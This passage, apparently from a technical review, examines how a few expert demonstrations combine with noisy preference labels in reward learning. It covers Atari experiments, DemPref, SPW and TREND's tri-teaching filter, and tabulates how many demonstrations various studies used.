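| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from extra labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
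| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Q*bert, the shortest labelling schedule with demonstrations beat the full schedule without them, so the demonstrations replaced more than 5,000 labels. In most of the other games they made no significant difference. Preferences also helped, since combining them with demonstrations outscored pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. That count is from the paper's results section; the abstract gives seven out of nine.

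The best evidence that demonstrations can improve a reward model comes from Private Eye. Adding preferences to an imitation policy badly hurt performance in that game, unless the demonstrations also supplied automatic labels. Both versions trained the policy on the same demonstrations and differed only in the automatic labels, so the gain must have come through the reward model. Automatic labels also raised scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, two other games that are hard to explore.

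Demonstrations did harm in Enduro, a racing game, because the expert was mediocre. Every trained policy beat the expert, so the margin term kept pulling the policy back towards worse driving. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed that term during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy still depended on it. In Breakout, the automatic labels did harm because they favoured clips of an inferior strategy. The expert never used the best strategy, which is to knock a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

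A few demonstrations gave most of the benefit. Performance improved significantly with 20% of the recordings, typically a single episode, and scores with 50% were similar to those with the full set. But a single episode here contains a lot of data. Average episode length ranges from about 1,200 steps in Breakout to 15,000 in Q*bert, whereas a Meta-World episode has at most 500.

The recordings also took little human time. At 15 steps per second, the full set for one game took 12 to 84 minutes of play, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the 750 per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. They estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

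A policy could score well in these games even when its reward model was unfit for reuse. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse than the original because it learned behaviour that earned high reward from the model but not from the game. During the original training, new labels had corrected such errors as they appeared. These are three of the four games where demonstrations had helped most, so someone who saw only the original scores could easily have overrated the reward model.

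### Wrong labels with the recordings in place

Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by making the scripted annotator err at various rates. These runs used demonstrations and the full label schedule, but no automatic labels. Error rates of 5% to 10%, the range they had found for their human annotators, made little difference in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

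The result is little evidence of whether the demonstrations protected the learner, because every run had them. Testing that would take a second set of runs with the same errors and no demonstrations. Small error rates also did little harm because the reward model's loss included the same allowance for coin-toss answers that Christiano and colleagues used. This allowance amounts to 5% wrong answers, so the loss already accounted for errors of about this size. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the games where the policy relied most on its demonstrations, they evidently weren't enough to protect it.

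The human annotators' errors were systematic and more damaging, and the reward models went wrong despite the demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference, and the policy sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. Scores with human labels were clearly lower than with scripted labels in all three games, about the same in most of the others, and higher in Beamrider.

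The recordings also had to match what the policy saw. The blanked-out score area accidentally differed slightly between the recorded and live frames, which reduced scores to zero in the games that relied on demonstrations. Adding noise to make the policy less sensitive only hurt performance.

### A starting belief about the reward

A demonstration can also narrow down the possible rewards before the first comparison. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses a method of this kind called DemPref. Its reward is a weighted sum of a few designer-chosen features, not a neural network, so the robot has to learn only the weights. For a simulated car, the features are its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other cars.

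Write ω for the list of weights and Φ(ξ) for the features of a whole trajectory ξ, added up over its steps. The total reward is then ω · Φ(ξ). DemPref starts by treating all weights within a fixed size limit as equally likely. It assumes that an expert tends to produce trajectories with high reward, though imperfectly, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\omega \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\omega\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

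The number β represents how much to trust the demonstrations. For simplicity, the formula omits a divisor that covers every trajectory the expert could have produced and that also depends on ω. Without this divisor, the belief can favour weights that give a high reward to the demonstration and to almost every other trajectory.

The demonstrations give an initial belief about the reward, which the comparisons then update. Each answer multiplies the probability of every candidate set of reward weights ω by the chance, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a person with those weights would have given that answer.

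Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, A and B, and A is the true one. A demonstration earns a total of 20 under A and 0 under B. With β at 0.1, the value in the 2019 experiments, the demonstration shifts the odds to e², or about 7.4 to 1 in favour of A. The person then compares two trajectories, and the chance that they pick the first is 90% under A and 20% under B. If they pick the first, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of 4.5, but if they pick the second, the odds fall by a factor of 8, which cancels the demonstration's contribution.

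With no flipped labels, each answer to a question like this multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 3.1 (a geometric average). If 30% of the answers flip at random and the update ignores the flips, the factor drops to 1.3, and at 40% it is almost exactly 1. The demonstration is therefore worth about two clean answers, or seven answers at 30% noise. At 40% noise, it is the only useful evidence, however many such questions the person answers. This example is invented, but it shows how a demonstration could gain value as labels get worse. A misleading demonstration gains influence in the same way, because noisy answers are slow to correct it.

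### DemPref in simulation and on a real arm

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on the simulated car, a lunar lander, and a simulated Fetch robot whose arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They compared the learned weights directly with the true ones, so the results concern the reward and not just the policy. Ten comparisons with one demonstration gave the same accuracy as about 30 comparisons without one for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm.

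Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one. They helped with the lander, and with the car for about the first ten comparisons. For the arm, they did worse than a single demonstration, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to demonstration quality, since good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm. The update adds up the evidence from all the demonstrations, so three flawed ones concentrate the belief more strongly on the wrong reward. In the example above, three demonstrations would shift the odds to about 400 to 1, even if they were flawed.

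They also tried keeping the demonstration as an option in each question, where the person ranks it alongside two new trajectories and the top-ranked option replaces it in the next question. This resembles the automatic Atari labels, except that a person decides whether the expert's clip is better. It helped more when the initial demonstration was poor. In driving, ten of these questions achieved as much as about 20 ordinary ones when the demonstration was good, and as much as far more than 25 when it was poor.

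Fifteen people then each used two systems to train a real Fetch robot with a seven-joint arm. One system learned a reward from five demonstrations alone, and the other was DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Each system trained a policy in simulation on its learned reward, then ran it on the robot with the objects in a new arrangement. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref and preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both).

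The robot that learned only from demonstrations sometimes didn't reach for the goal. In several cases the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the new arrangements the block stood closer to the arm. Many participants had also struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. The study shows that comparisons can correct a reward learned from clumsy demonstrations, but not how much the demonstrations improved on comparisons alone, because no participant trained a robot that way.

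### Which questions to ask, and when

The error rate depends partly on which questions are asked. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* and found a flaw in how DemPref chose comparisons. It selected questions whose answers it couldn't predict. A choice between two identical trajectories meets that condition perfectly, but the answer reveals nothing. A less extreme example is asking someone whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

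Their replacement chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(\text{answer}\mid\omega)\right]$$

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure even with a settled preference, as with the two merging speeds. Subtracting the second term steers the robot towards questions that people can answer. In simulation, this led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and faster learning. Participants found the new questions significantly easier in studies with 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for the real arm.

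Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration contributes the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that already has one can choose better questions. They present a proof that this order is never worse. The proof is sound for a single question, but for a longer series it assumes the best possible sequence of questions, whereas DemPref picks each question only for its immediate value. They acknowledge elsewhere that this shortcut has no guarantee when the measure is information gain. Their simulations, with 100 runs in each of four tasks, support putting demonstrations first, but the differences were small.

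Neither DemPref paper flips labels or varies the error rate. In the extended version, the simulated people err only as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, mostly on pairs with similar rewards. Both papers therefore mainly test learning from few labels. The method also needs a designer who can list the right features in advance, which is much of the work that preference-based learning was meant to avoid.

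### Weights inside the preference loss

Gao and colleagues use a demonstration to correct the nearly flat scores that they found along segments in standard reward models. Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), takes each labelled segment and does the following:

1. For every step, it finds the most similar state and action anywhere in the expert recordings and measures the distance d between the two.
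2. It converts the distances into weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for smaller distances.
3. It replaces the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum, and trains the reward model on the labels as usual.

The weight of step t and the segment's weighted total are

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-d_k/\tau)}, \qquad R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

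The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour the steps closest to the expert. For example, a segment might have three steps at distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 from the expert, with τ at 0.7. The values of exp(−distance/τ) are 0.751, 0.240 and 0.057, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.72, 0.23 and 0.05. A label for this segment changes the first step's score about 13 times as strongly as the third's. At a very high temperature, all three weights would be close to a third, and the method would match the standard model apart from a change of scale.

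In SPW, closeness to the expert increases the label's effect on a step's score but adds no reward itself. The label determines whether the score goes up or down. The weights depend only on differences in distance within a segment, so distances of 10.2, 11.0 and 12.0 would produce the same three weights as 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0, even though the first segment is much farther from the expert's path.

### One demonstration on Meta-World

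Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight Meta-World tasks with one demonstration and 100 or 200 labels. The policy learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without interacting with the environment. Every preference-based method used the same policy-learning algorithm, and SPW uses the demonstration only to set the weights, so its gains over the standard model come through the reward. This makes the test cleaner than one where the policy also imitates the expert.

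Gao and colleagues also adapted three older ways of using a demonstration to the offline setting. The first pretrains the policy by behaviour cloning, as in the Atari work. The second pretrains the reward model on scores from SEABO (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a method that gives higher rewards to steps closer to an expert's, and then refines the model with preferences. The third adds automatic labels that rank the expert above other behaviour. They call it D-REX, after an earlier method that created rankings by degrading demonstrations.

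The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. The averages across tasks are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Box closing, 100 labels | Sweeping into a hole, 100 labels | Lever pulling, 100 labels | All eight tasks, 100 labels | All eight tasks, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no demonstration | 1.6 | 32.4 | 98.0 | 45.2 | 42.5 |
| Policy pretraining | 0.0 | 38.0 | 87.2 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
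| Reward pretraining | 0.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| Automatic labels (D-REX) | 0.8 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 47.2 | 44.9 |
| SPW | 46.8 | 57.6 | 98.4 | 62.1 | 68.7 |

The largest gain was in box closing, where SPW combined the single demonstration with preferences and succeeded in 46.8% of tests. Behaviour cloning from the demonstration alone succeeded in 17.6%, and preferences alone in 1.6%. In lever pulling, the standard model left almost no room for improvement. The best method without a demonstration, which arranges segments in ranked lists, averaged 54% with 100 labels and 56% with 200, and it beat SPW at handle pulling with both label counts. The spread between runs was often 10 to 15 percentage points, so small differences on single tasks mean little.

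The learned rewards improved as well. On a peg-unplugging task, Gao and colleagues measured the KL divergence, or mismatch, between the distributions of learned and true rewards. It was 4.46 for the standard model and 0.48 for SPW. On a box-closing task, SPW's scores along a segment also closely followed the rise and fall of the true reward.

Pretraining the policy brought no benefit on average, and pretraining the reward model made results worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that both kinds of pretraining overfit the network to the expert's narrow range of behaviour. The offline setting may matter just as much for the policy. In Atari, a pretrained policy reached parts of the game that random play never found, which gave the annotator more informative clips to compare. An offline policy can't affect which clips are available. The offline policy also stopped learning from the demonstration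 after pretraining, whereas the Atari policy kept learning from it. The result is therefore weak evidence against pretraining in a system like TREND, where the robot explores.

Reward pretraining differs from DemPref in a similar way. DemPref assigns a probability to each possible reward, and these probabilities affect how far new answers shift its estimate. A pretrained network provides one set of scores, with no measure of how reliable they are.

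Automatic labels gave mixed results, helping a lot with sweeping into a hole and hurting with lever pulling. Success with them fell in five of the eight tasks when the number of real labels rose from 100 to 200. Gao and colleagues think the automatic labels conflicted with the real ones. They may be right, but the standard model, which had no automatic labels, also did worse in five of the eight tasks when it got more labels, so the drop could be ordinary variation between runs.

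How the weights enter the training also matters. Gao and colleagues tested a variant that kept the plain sum and added a second loss term, which pushed each step's reward towards its weighted share of the segment's total. With 200 labels, this variant succeeded in 37% of tests on a sweeping task, compared with 75% for SPW. They attribute the gap to conflict between the two loss terms.

### Human labels, and what a flipped label would do

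These comparisons vary the number of labels but not their accuracy. Gao and colleagues also ran SPW on two of the tasks with 200 labels from experienced human annotators. It succeeded in 56% of tests at box closing and 70% at sweeping into a hole, compared with 41% and 64% with 200 scripted labels. With the human labels, the version that adds automatic labels reached 2% and 40%. However, the annotators compared segments from policies of different skill levels, which probably made many of the pairs easy to judge, and the paper doesn't report the annotators' error rate. The test shows that SPW works with careful human labels, but not how well it works with careless ones.

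SPW has no way to reject wrong labels, and it weights a segment's steps the same way whether the label is right or wrong. A wrong label therefore has the most effect on the step that most resembles the demonstration. Suppose the three-step segment above is the better of its pair, but the label prefers the other segment and the reward model rates the two equally. The slope of the loss with respect to the segment's total is then 0.5. For the score of the most expert-like step, the slope is 0.36, compared with 0.17 if all steps had equal weight, so training lowers that score about twice as strongly.

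If the flips are random, this concentration might still help. Labels from many segments would affect the learned reward at the same few states near the expert's path, so correct labels could outweigh wrong ones there with less data. Systematic errors wouldn't cancel. If an annotator consistently preferred the wrong way of gripping a handle, the robot would learn that preference faster, because SPW concentrates each of those labels on the moments when the gripper is close to where the expert's was.

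## What happened when one to three demonstrations were combined with up to 40% wrong labels?

Huang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with one to three demonstrations and varied the share of wrong preference labels, flipping up to 40% of them. They report success rates above 80% on all three of their Meta-World tasks. The SPW and DemPref experiments varied the number of labels but not the share that were wrong.

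TREND combines the demonstrations with a filter called tri-teaching. The filter selects the labels that the reward models learn from, while the demonstrations train the policy. The two act on different networks, so adding them one at a time gives some indication of where the improvement comes from.

### Tri-teaching

TREND trains three reward models, as PEBBLE does, and also uses them to filter the labels. For each batch of labelled pairs:

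1. Each reward model computes its loss on every pair.
2. Each model selects the 60% of pairs on which its loss is lowest.
3. Model 1 passes its selection to model 2, model 2 passes its own to model 3, and model 3 passes its own to model 1.
4. Each model takes a training step on the pairs it received.

Suppose a batch has five labels, and model 1's losses on them are 0.05, 0.31, 0.69, 1.31 and 3.0. The three labels with the lowest losses go to model 2. The label with a loss of 3.0 is left out because model 1 gave the annotator's choice a probability of only 5%. The models rank the labels again in every batch, so a label that is left out can return. RIME keeps every label below a threshold, but TREND always keeps the same share, even if the batch contains no wrong labels.

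The exchange is meant to stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. Suppose model 1 has memorised a wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.9. Its loss on that label is only 0.11, so the label would stay in its training data if that data were selected using its own losses. TREND uses model 3's losses instead. If model 3 gives the wrong label a probability of 0.3, its loss is 1.2 and the label probably drops out of model 1's training. The label still reaches model 2, but it reaches model 3 only if model 2's loss on it also becomes low.

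This works only if the models differ, so each starts from different random weights and sees the pairs in a different order. Li and colleagues trace the idea to co-teaching, a supervised learning method in which networks select training examples for one another. Huang and colleagues use three models because earlier preference-based methods did. They also mention using an odd number to avoid ties, although the cycle involves no vote.

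At the start of training, the reward models have learned nothing about the task, so their selection of labels is close to arbitrary. The filter becomes useful once they have learned the pattern most labels follow. RIME's warm start gives its reward model some early training, but TREND has no equivalent. Any early help in TREND has to come from better pairs to compare, which is one of the benefits Huang and colleagues expect from demonstrations.

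### How the demonstrations train the policy

The policy first learns from the recordings by behaviour cloning, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. It then starts to practise the task, and the program keeps mixing the recordings into its training. At first, half of each training batch consists of expert steps. That share falls steadily to a quarter over the first 50,000 time steps and then stays there. The other steps come from the replay buffer. The policy's loss is

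$$L = L_{SAC} + 4.0\, L_{BC}$$

The soft actor-critic term uses the robot's own steps, and the cloning term uses the expert's.

The cloning term is an average over expert steps, so the falling share of expert steps makes it noisier without making it smaller. Its weight also stays at 4.0 until training ends, so the formula doesn't phase out imitation. In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues did try phasing out their imitation term, which helped in the game where the expert was mediocre.

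The learned reward can still pull the policy away from the expert's actions. Let a be one of the four numbers in the expert's action and x the policy's choice for it. The imitation penalty, 4(x − a)², has slope 8(x − a). If the critic's estimate rises by k for each unit increase in x, the two slopes balance when x is k/8 above a. This leaves out SAC's bonus for random exploration and assumes that the state is equally common in both sources of data. The policy therefore moves 0.125 away from the expert's choice when k = 1, and 1 unit away when k = 8. In states the expert never visited, the critic has even more influence because there are no expert actions to copy.

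### The experiment

Huang and colleagues used more demonstrations on the harder tasks:

| Task | Difficulty | Demonstrations | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | Easy | 1 | 1 million |
| Drawer opening | Moderate | 2 | 1 million |
| Hammering | Hard | 3 | 2 million |

The scripted annotator flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers at random, and each method had five runs in each condition.

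Huang and colleagues compared TREND with behaviour cloning alone and with PEBBLE and RIME, each run with and without demonstrations. The versions with demonstrations received the same ones as TREND and used them in the same way. This is a much fairer test than comparing TREND only with methods that had no expert data.

The comparison with RIME may still favour TREND. RIME's warm start happens during the exploration phase, so if demonstrations replaced that phase in RIME too, they may have removed the warm start. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they kept it. When Cheng and colleagues removed the warm start, RIME's success on button pressing fell from 80% to 65% at 30% noise. They also tested random flips only up to 30% noise, so RIME's thresholds may not suit random flips at 40%.

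Huang and colleagues don't give the number of preference labels either. Without it, TREND is hard to compare with results in other papers, since doubling the labels doubled RIME's success on button pressing at 30% noise. It is also unclear how much labelling a person would have to do to use the method.

### Results at 40% noise

TREND did better than every baseline on all three tasks at all three noise rates. Huang and colleagues report that, at 40% noise, it beat baselines given the same number of demonstrations by nearly 40 percentage points on button pressing, 60 on drawer opening and 70 on hammering. On average, the baselines either achieved half of TREND's success rate or failed completely.

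Cloning alone is an especially useful baseline because it shows how well imitation works without a reward. Huang and colleagues plot its success rate but give no numbers for it in the text. If TREND's reported leads over the baselines include its lead over cloning, they set an upper limit on cloning's success rate. TREND reached about 90% on button pressing, so cloning reached at most about 50%. If TREND scored between 80% and 90% on the other two tasks, cloning reached at most 20% to 30% on drawer opening and 10% to 20% on hammering. These limits apply at every noise rate because cloning uses no preference labels. If these limits are right, imitation alone doesn't explain TREND's success, especially on the harder tasks.

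TREND's leads are probably too large to be due to chance, even with only five runs per condition. At 30% noise, Cheng and colleagues found standard deviations between RIME runs of 28 percentage points on button pressing and 42 on hammering. If the runs in this experiment varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 18 points on button pressing and 27 on hammering. TREND's leads on both tasks are more than twice these standard errors.

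### Adding the filter and the demonstration separately

Huang and colleagues then tested each component on button pressing with 40% of the labels wrong.

| | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| No filter (PEBBLE) | Complete failure | Some success, but weak |
| Tri-teaching | About 40% | About 90% |

Both versions with a demonstration used the same cloning loss. The only difference between them was the filter, which affects just what the reward models learn. So the gain from weak performance to about 90% with the filter is good evidence that it improved the learned reward.

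With the filter in place, adding the demonstration raised success from about 40% to about 90%. This gain is harder to explain because the demonstration changed both the policy's starting point and its loss. The policy could have improved because it had an expert to copy, because its behaviour led to a better reward model, or for both reasons.

It is also unclear whether the filter and the demonstration strengthen each other. Huang and colleagues don't give a number for the demonstration without the filter, but the reported lead of nearly 40 points implies at most about 50%. The filter alone reached about 40%, so the two gains add up if the demonstration alone was near 50%, but if it was much lower, the combination achieved more than the two gains added together.

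Huang and colleagues ran this four-way comparison only on the easiest task and at one noise rate. On hammering, they tested whether the models need to exchange labels. With 40% of the labels wrong, models that each trained on their own lowest-loss labels did better than PEBBLE, which had no filter, but worse than the cycle, where models exchange labels. So choosing labels by loss helps on its own, and exchanging them helps further.

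### What the filter does to the labels

The filter's effect on label quality is easier to measure, because the experimenters know which labels they flipped. An earlier version of the paper by Huang and colleagues reports how much the filter raised the share of correct labels on hammering at five noise rates. The first two columns below show those results. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming that the filter keeps 60 of every 100 labels.

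| Noise rate | Correct among kept labels | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels lost | Information compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 30% | 1.2 times |
| 25% | 91% | 78% | 27% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 88% | 75% | 25% | 2.1 times |
| 35% | 84% | 72% | 23% | 3.0 times |
| 40% | 79% | 68% | 21% | 5.0 times |

At 40% noise, 60 of every 100 labels are correct. The filter keeps 60 of the 100, and about 47 of those are correct. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule for near-ties, the original 100 labels carry as much information as 4 clean ones and the filtered 60 carry as much as 20, so filtering increases the information about fivefold.

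That calculation wrongly treats the kept pairs as a random sample. A label has low loss when a model confidently predicts it, so the filter favours pairs with confident predictions. Suppose the reward models confidently predict the correct label for 50 of the 100 pairs and give both labels equal probability for the other 50. With 40% of the labels flipped, each group has 30 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. The filter keeps the 30 correct labels in the first group, because those have the lowest losses. It fills the other 30 places from the second group, where every label has the same loss, so about 18 of those are correct and 12 are wrong.

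In this invented example, 48 of the 60 kept labels (80%) are correct, almost exactly the share Huang and colleagues measured. But the labels on the uncertain pairs are still 40% wrong, and there are fewer of them. The improvement is entirely on pairs the models could already rank correctly. Removing wrong labels from these easy pairs still helps somewhat, since they strongly affect the reward model, but the models would learn little new from it. The overall share of correct labels can't show how close TREND comes to this case.

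The filter also benefits from being set to keep 60% of the labels, which is exactly the share that are correct at 40% noise. At 20% noise, the same setting discards at least 20 of every 80 correct labels, which is part of the reason the gain in information is so small there. Huang and colleagues tested keeping 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% of the labels on hammering at 40% noise. They found TREND generally robust to the choice, though performance could fall if the rate was too high or too low. All four rates are close to the true share of correct labels, so the test doesn't show what a badly wrong estimate would do.

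Huang and colleagues suggest matching the rate to an estimate of how many labels are correct. That is easy with a scripted annotator, but with real people someone would first have to check a sample of the labels. (The earlier copy gives the rate as 0.4. It tests the same range of 50% to 65%, so 0.4 may refer to the share that the filter discards.)

### Labels from a vision-language model

Random flips are artificial errors, so Huang and colleagues also tried labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model that Google released in 2024. They gave it images of the two segments and a description of the task, and asked which segment was better. They skipped pairs that the model labelled too similar to compare. They took this procedure from RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a reward from such labels without filtering them.

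On drawer opening, the model labelled 60.7% of the pairs correctly and 36.4% wrongly, and gave no preference on the other 2.9%. Without those 2.9%, about 37.5% of the training labels were wrong. RL-VLM-F succeeded in about 20% of tests with these labels, and in about 40% with one demonstration added. TREND succeeded in about 90%.

TREND probably had an extra demonstration in this comparison. Its standard setting for drawer opening is two, and Huang and colleagues kept the same settings in all experiments unless they stated otherwise, which they don't here. The extra demonstration is unlikely to explain the whole 50-point gap, because TREND led by about 60 points on the same task with scripted labels at 40% noise, when both sides had two demonstrations. But the size of the lead in the vision-language test is uncertain, and without a run using the filter alone, we can't tell how much of it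 came from demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues did not test the quality of the filtered labels or the type of errors in this experiment. Li and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment suggests that a vision-language model's errors can be much less harmful than random ones, so the 36.4% error rate on drawer opening may have been easier to overcome than the same rate of random flips. RL-VLM-F's low score shows that the labels still harmed a learner without a filter.

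On hammering and button pressing, up to 50% of Gemini's labels were wrong, and both TREND and the baseline performed poorly. If the errors are random, labels with a 50% error rate contain no information, so no filter could recover a useful reward from them. Huang and colleagues attribute these errors to the simulation's appearance, the camera angle and the model's difficulty interpreting events over time. Newer vision-language models may make fewer mistakes, but the result shows that TREND still needs labels that are right more often than wrong.

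### Did the demonstrations improve the reward?

TREND reached about 90% success on button pressing with one demonstration, the filter and scripted labels at 40% noise. It struggled on the same task when the labels came from the vision-language model, presumably with the same demonstration and cloning loss. So TREND's policies depend on a learned reward that is at least partly right, but this doesn't show that the demonstrations helped to make it right.

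The demonstrations could not directly affect the reward models, whose loss contains only preference labels. Huang and colleagues store the demonstrations separately from the robot's own experience, and they don't describe any labels that compare expert clips with the robot's, as the automatic labels in the Atari experiments did. They write that demonstrations ensure that some of the training data is free of noise. This is true for the policy, but the reward models still learn entirely from noisy labels.

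Huang and colleagues argue that demonstrations help indirectly, because after behaviour cloning the policy explores better and produces more informative pairs. They say this helps especially on hard tasks, where PEBBLE's exploration rarely finds anything useful. In hammering, for example, a random policy may never pick up the hammer. The annotator can then compare only clips of aimless arm movements, and even perfect labels wouldn't teach the reward model that hitting the target matters. A cloned policy might grasp the hammer in some clips and miss it in others, which gives the annotator a meaningful choice.

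Better pairs could also make the filter more accurate. A reward model can quickly learn that clips with the hammer in the gripper usually win, and a flipped label on such a pair then stands out by its high loss. When all the clips look equally aimless, the model has no clear pattern to learn, so wrong labels are harder to find.

The argument is plausible, and it fits the Atari results, where imitation helped most in games that were hard to explore. Gao and colleagues' contrary finding on pretraining is weak evidence against it because their set of clips was fixed. Cloning could also have the opposite effect, because a policy that stays close to one recording may produce many similar clips, and comparing them would provide little information.

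The demonstrations may instead have helped mainly by protecting the policy from a poor reward, which would not require the reward model to improve. A permanent cloning loss keeps pulling the policy back towards the expert's actions, which counters the kind of forgetting that Cheng and colleagues saw under a biased critic. Huang and colleagues similarly describe the cloning loss as a form of regularisation that stops the policy from relying too heavily on noisy preferences.

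The published experiments can't separate these explanations. Huang and colleagues say that cloning is significantly more effective than PEBBLE's exploration phase, but every version with demonstrations used them both before and during the robot's practice. A run with cloning only at the start would have tested whether a better starting policy is enough. They varied the weight of the later cloning loss from 2.0 to 4.5 on hammering and found that TREND worked across that range, but they didn't try a weight of zero.

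They also did not compare the quality of the labels or rewards with and without demonstrations; they measured correct labels only with and without the filter. Repeating those measurements with the filter always on, and the demonstrations added or removed, would show whether demonstrations help the filter find wrong labels. A more direct test would compare the learned rewards with the true reward on the same set of clips, as Rajaram and colleagues did for SARA. This would take little extra work, since the simulator already computes the true reward. One could also freeze the reward models and train a new policy on them without demonstrations. When Ibarz and colleagues did this in Atari, they found that several reward models that had produced high-scoring policies were unfit for reuse.

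At least with scripted labels, button pressing always had one demonstration, drawer opening two and hammering three, so the results also don't show whether hammering needed all three or whether a second demonstration would have improved button pressing.

### Independent evidence

No independent replication of TREND appears to have been published. Huang and colleagues presented it at ICRA, a major robotics conference, in 2025. TREND still had no public code when Li and colleagues published their comparison in January 2026. Anyone replicating it would have to decide several details that the paper doesn't give, including the number of labels and whether the critic also learns from the expert's steps.

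Li and colleagues ran PEBBLE and RIME without demonstrations on two of the same tasks, with 20,000 labels for button pressing and 80,000 for hammering. They measured average return over five runs, not success rate.

| Method and task | 10% random flips | 40% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, button press | 2,216 | 237 |
| RIME, button press | 3,806 | 1,238 |
| PEBBLE, hammering | 2,478 | 468 |
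| RIME, hammering | 4,058 | 972 |

These results support the claim that 40% noise is very damaging without demonstrations. PEBBLE's return on button pressing fell by almost 90%, consistent with its complete failure in TREND's experiment. RIME kept about a third of its return on button pressing and a quarter on hammering, despite its filter and a large supply of labels. Li and colleagues didn't test either method with demonstrations, so only Huang and colleagues provide evidence that a few demonstrations can make up for this loss.

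## How many demonstrations are needed?

The number needed depends on the task, how much the starting positions vary, the share of wrong labels, and how the learner uses the demonstrations. Published counts range from one to 120, and the low ones tend to occur under favourable conditions.

Starting positions are a clear example. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a real robot on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and hanging up a spoon, with a method called AutoSERL. Given the same training time, AutoSERL had higher success rates with one demonstration than SERL, an earlier method, had with 20. But the task set-up never varied in that comparison, so one demonstration covered most of the situations the robot would meet. Huang and colleagues tested TREND on a harder problem, in which every episode started from a random state.

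The number of demonstrations needed can rise quickly as the task varies more. Suppose a policy cloned from one recording can open a drawer within 5 centimetres of its recorded position, and the drawer can be anywhere along a 30-centimetre line. Three evenly spaced recordings cover the whole line, while three at random positions cover about two-thirds of it on average. If the drawer can also shift by 30 centimetres at right angles to the line, covering every position takes nine recordings. Reinforcement learning can fill some of the gaps, but only where the learned reward is good enough to guide it.

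The number needed also depends on how the learner uses the demonstrations. If they only have to guide exploration, one recording that reaches the interesting part of the task may be enough. A policy that copies the expert's actions needs recordings of the situations it will face. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses demonstrations to rule out whole classes of policies before the first comparison, and its theory requires far more than three. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) improves an existing robot policy with automatically generated preferences, and normally uses 120 demonstrations.

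| Study | Tasks | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Was the number varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (TREND) | Three Meta-World tasks | 1, 2 or 3, by task | Number not given; 20–40% flipped | Only 0 against 1, on button pressing |
| Gao and colleagues (SPW) | Eight Meta-World tasks | 1 | 100 or 200; no flips added | Not in the main experiments |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | 3 to 9 episodes | 1,133 to 6,800; no flips in the main runs | Yes: 20%, 50% and all of the recordings |
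| Bıyık and colleagues (DemPref) | Simulated car, lander and arm | 1 or 3 | 25; errors mostly on close pairs | Yes: 0, 1 and 3 |
| Macuglia and colleagues (BRIDGE) | Two small grid-like problems, a simulated arm and a four-legged walker | 2, 10, 20 or 30, by task | New ones every round; no errors on the arm and walker | Yes, on the grid and the arm |
| *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* | Three manipulation tasks | 120 | Generated automatically | Yes: 0, 40 and 120 |

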